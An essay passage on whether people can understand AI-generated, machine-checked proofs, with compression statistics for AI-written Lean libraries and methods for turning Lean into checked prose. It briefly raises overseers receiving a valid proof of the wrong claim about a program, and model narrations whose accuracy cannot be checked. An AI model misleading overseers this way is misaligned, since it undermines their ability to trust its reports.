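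This seems too strong as a claim about trust. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, so they don't have to take Alpöge's word either. Mathematicians also rely on each other for results outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. But running a checker shows only that the theorem is true, so the complaint about missing insight still applies.

Cohn (2026) makes a more practical argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to ask, so they can't count on asking for an answer and using it without knowing why it is true. Overseers face the same problem when a model gives them a valid proof of the wrong claim about a program.

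In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. They warn that manuscripts in such numbers will use up the limited time people have for telling good work from bad. They may be right, and that is a reason to value good exposition, since it reduces the time each reader needs.

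Other mathematicians defend the results. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse an AI-made cure because they value the slow process of finding one themselves. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, so do their solutions. He adds that people can study and generalise a readable AI proof. He wrote this a month before Alpöge's release, which gave readers very little they could study or generalise.

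There is some evidence that people can come to understand a result produced by AI. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on this work, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture for the real numbers.

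Some results may go unexplained, however. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so, because mathematicians give credit for proving theorems and very little for explaining them. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to attract explainers anyway. When Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Few of the hundreds of other AI results will draw such a crowd, so AI systems may have to write most of the explanations too.

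### Why named lemmas help a reader

A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. To see what a good one adds, take 8,051 again, which equals 83 × 97. Here are two short theorems in Lean:

```
theorem not_prime : ¬ Nat.Prime 8051 := by norm_num

theorem squares (a b : ℤ) :
    a^2 - b^2 = (a - b) * (a + b) := by ring
```

The first theorem states that 8,051 is not prime. The command `norm_num` makes Lean do the arithmetic, so the reader doesn't see the factors. The second states that a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). Since 8,051 is 90² − 7², it must equal (90 − 7)(90 + 7), which is 83 × 97. Unlike the first theorem, the second also helps the reader see that other numbers are not prime, such as 3,599, which is 60² − 1².

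Names also reduce how much a reader has to take in. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it stands out because nested definitions and lemmas can compress it so much. For example, writing 999,999 as tally marks takes 999,999 strokes, but the ancient Egyptians had separate signs for 1, 10, 100 and so on, and with six of these they could write any number below a million in at most 54 symbols.

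Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares naming a repeated argument in a proof to replacing repeated code with a named function. The name saves space and shows the reader that the same reasoning is used each time. An AI that fails to introduce such names may produce a proof that is needlessly long and hard to follow. Letovsky suggests that such a proof may have a clearer equivalent, and that size, relative to a shared library of known results, is one sign of clarity. The `norm_num` example shows that size can't be the only sign, because that proof is very short without being clear.

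### Measuring AI-written Lean

In a 2025 talk, Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked whether it would impede understanding if people could get proofs at the push of a button but the proofs were terrible. Her slides, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025), criticised examples that AI developers had published. Researchers have since measured AI-written proofs in bulk.

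In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. He measured the fully expanded proofs that Lean checks after running commands such as `norm_num`, including how much of the possible compression each proof achieved. If a proof takes 1,000 steps with every repetition written out and 600 with each repeated piece appearing only once, an 800-step version achieves half of the possible compression. The figure was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for mathlib's. Among proofs that use no automation, it was 55% for OpenAI's and 86% for mathlib's.

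Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs also saved no space. Forty percent of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. This isn't necessarily bad for readers, since a claim used only once can still give them a useful place to pause in a long argument. Aryal found that the proofs were long mostly because they called more automation. Without that automation, they had no more repetition to remove than mathlib's proofs, but less of it had been removed.

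In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) looked at how whole libraries fit together. They counted a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even when an AI drafted some of it. In the table below, an inline claim is an intermediate fact that stays inside one proof, where no other proof can use it. "Text used once" is the share of a library's text that is in results or definitions that exactly one other result or definition refers to. A private result is one that other files can't use.

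| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI-written libraries keep more of their reasoning where other proofs cannot reuse it. Atlas and CSLib Frontier also contain long chains of lemmas, each used only to prove the next. These chains divide a proof into steps without producing parts that other proofs could use.

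The evidence on reuse is weaker than the evidence on inline claims, because FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti have less single-use text than the human-written PhysLib. A proof's purpose also matters. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these average 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. A person or model who wants to prove a single theorem has little reason to prepare lemmas for others. But only 3.3% of the archive's results are marked private, so purpose can't explain the difference in how often results are marked private. Asher and Pellegrino have not shown that any of these numbers track what reviewers mean by quality, and they did not test readers.

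Another study measures *compression debt*, which is how much of a proof is written out in full when named lemmas could have replaced it. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) is a summary by a language model, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that the study compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long. Both people and agents were less likely to build on theorems with more compression debt. Later maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so similar maintenance of the agents' proofs would leave most of the gap.

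### From Lean to prose

The Riemann proof shows how people can get from Lean to an explanation. The first step is to map the proof's dependencies. Lean records which earlier results each theorem uses, so software can draw the whole proof as a network. The network contains over a million results, far too many to read, so the useful places to look are bottlenecks, single statements that connect one large part of the argument to another.

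*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, groups the proof into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. The main bottleneck is an estimate for *G*(*x*), a sum over prime numbers. Lean confirms that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the estimate holds, so a reader can assume the estimate and study the rest separately.

Once the parts are clear, someone can state the idea. The estimate shows that, for suitable families of such sums and any small ε,

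*G*(*x*) ≤ *x*^(½ + 9ε)

at every point between *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), for values of *Y* as large as you like. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. That zero would force the sum to grow too fast to stay below *x*^0.59 throughout such ranges. But the estimate with ε = 0.01 keeps it below exactly that, so the zero can't exist. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the line at ½. The non-trivial zeros lie symmetrically about that line, so there are none to the left either.

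A reader with some university mathematics can follow this in a few minutes and explain why the estimate is enough, but will have little idea why it is true. Proving the estimate is the hard part, and the proof uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", a construction from an advanced part of number theory.

The next step is to write the argument out. Within a day of the release, Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a 265-page version followed the day after. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate in the style of classical number theory, then reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both make progress in explaining how the proof fits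 together, but neither covers its hardest part.

The last step is to check the prose against the Lean, because readers who can't follow the code won't notice if the prose misreports it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a method for checking single statements. One model translates the Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to keep any mistakes it finds. A second model compares the translation with the original mathematical claim, looking for problems such as a missing assumption. It also looks for assumptions that nothing can satisfy. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every prime divisible by 4 is greater than a trillion, because no prime is divisible by 4.

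To check a whole exposition, developers could translate the prose back into Lean, which has become much more practical. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. If a model that had never seen the original code could formalise each lemma in the prose and prove it from the earlier ones, the argument would be sound. But a strong model can fill gaps that a reader could not. The prose might also give a different argument from the original proof, as a translator model can when it only has to keep the solver's answer.

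Nobody appears to have published an error rate for long expositions of this kind. Formalisation in the usual direction, from prose to Lean, shows why one is needed. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but that the results contained many errors. Experts could estimate the error rate for prose by checking a random sample of its claims against the Lean source. They would also need to count the important steps that the prose leaves out.

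Developers can avoid some of this work by producing the prose and the Lean together. For an earlier result about the zeta function, Anthropic had Claude write a paper and produce a Lean version in parallel, while two of the company's mathematicians studied the work to understand it. OpenAI released ten results in 2026, each with a manuscript, a Lean proof and a narration of the model's thinking. The narration could show readers where an idea came from, which finished proofs often leave out. But Lean can check only the argument, so readers have no similar assurance that the narration is accurate.

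### A short answer that still needs explaining

Machine-checked proofs can be hard to follow for reasons other than length. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial function reverses the mapping by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate. According to the conjecture, a function of this kind has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a nonzero constant.

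In 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Confirming a counterexample only requires computing the determinant and showing that two different points go to the same place, since no function can undo that. In a July post titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify it extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

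A reader can confirm every line of this answer without anyone shortening or translating it first, and still have no idea why those polynomials work when so many others don't, or how to construct another example. An explanation has to supply the structure behind the formula, which a tool that compresses proofs won't necessarily find.

### Testing whether readers understand a proof

Mathematics educators have developed a way to test this kind of understanding. *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos et al., 2012) distinguishes seven things to ask about. The table gives invented questions about the proof that 8,051 is not prime because it is 90² − 7².

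| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime number? |
| Logical structure | Why is it enough to find one pair of factors? |
| Reasons for single steps | Why does 90² − 7² equal (90 − 7)(90 + 7)? |
| Main idea | Summarise the proof in one sentence. |
| How the parts fit together | Which part would work for any two squares? |
| Transfer | Use the same method to show that 3,599 is not prime. |
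| Use of examples | Try the rule with 5² − 2². |

The first three kinds of question concern individual statements, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. A Lean file helps most with the reasons for single steps, since it contains all of them. It doesn't state the main idea, and readers of a 17-million-line proof have little chance of working it out themselves. The transfer question is the closest to what overseers need.

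Researchers have used tests like these to show that readers can learn to get more out of an ordinary proof. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave students a short booklet on how to explain each line to themselves and connect it to earlier ones. Students who received it wrote better explanations and scored higher on a comprehension test than those who did not. Eye-tracking suggested that they also read with more effort. In a third experiment, the training worked in a real lecture course, and the benefit remained about three weeks later.

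Adding explanations to the proof was less successful. Lara Alcock's *e-Proofs* show a proof on screen and highlight parts of it while a recorded voice explains the reasoning. *Multimedia Resources Designed to Support Learning from Written Proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) compared them with printed proofs. Students who used the e-Proofs did about as well on an immediate test but remembered less later. The commentary may have replaced the students' own explanations, as thorough worked examples can.

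This is a reason to be cautious about having a model annotate every line of a difficult proof. But the evidence comes from undergraduates reading short proofs, and nobody could understand Alpöge's original files by trying harder. Someone first has to produce a version of such proofs that is short enough to study.

No one appears to have tested an AI-written exposition of a proof with questions like these. A first trial could use a shorter AI-written proof that has both a manuscript and a Lean version. Some graduate students would read only the manuscript, and others would be given the same total time to read both the manuscript and a model's exposition. Both groups would then answer questions and attempt a related problem without the text, and they would do so again a month later.

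Lean could supply some of the answers. To find out whether a proof uses a particular assumption, the researchers could delete the assumption and see whether the proof still compiles. If it doesn't, a reader who says the assumption plays no role in that proof is wrong. But Lean can't grade a summary of the main idea. Someone who already understands the proof has to do that, and for the newest proofs there may not yet be anyone who can.
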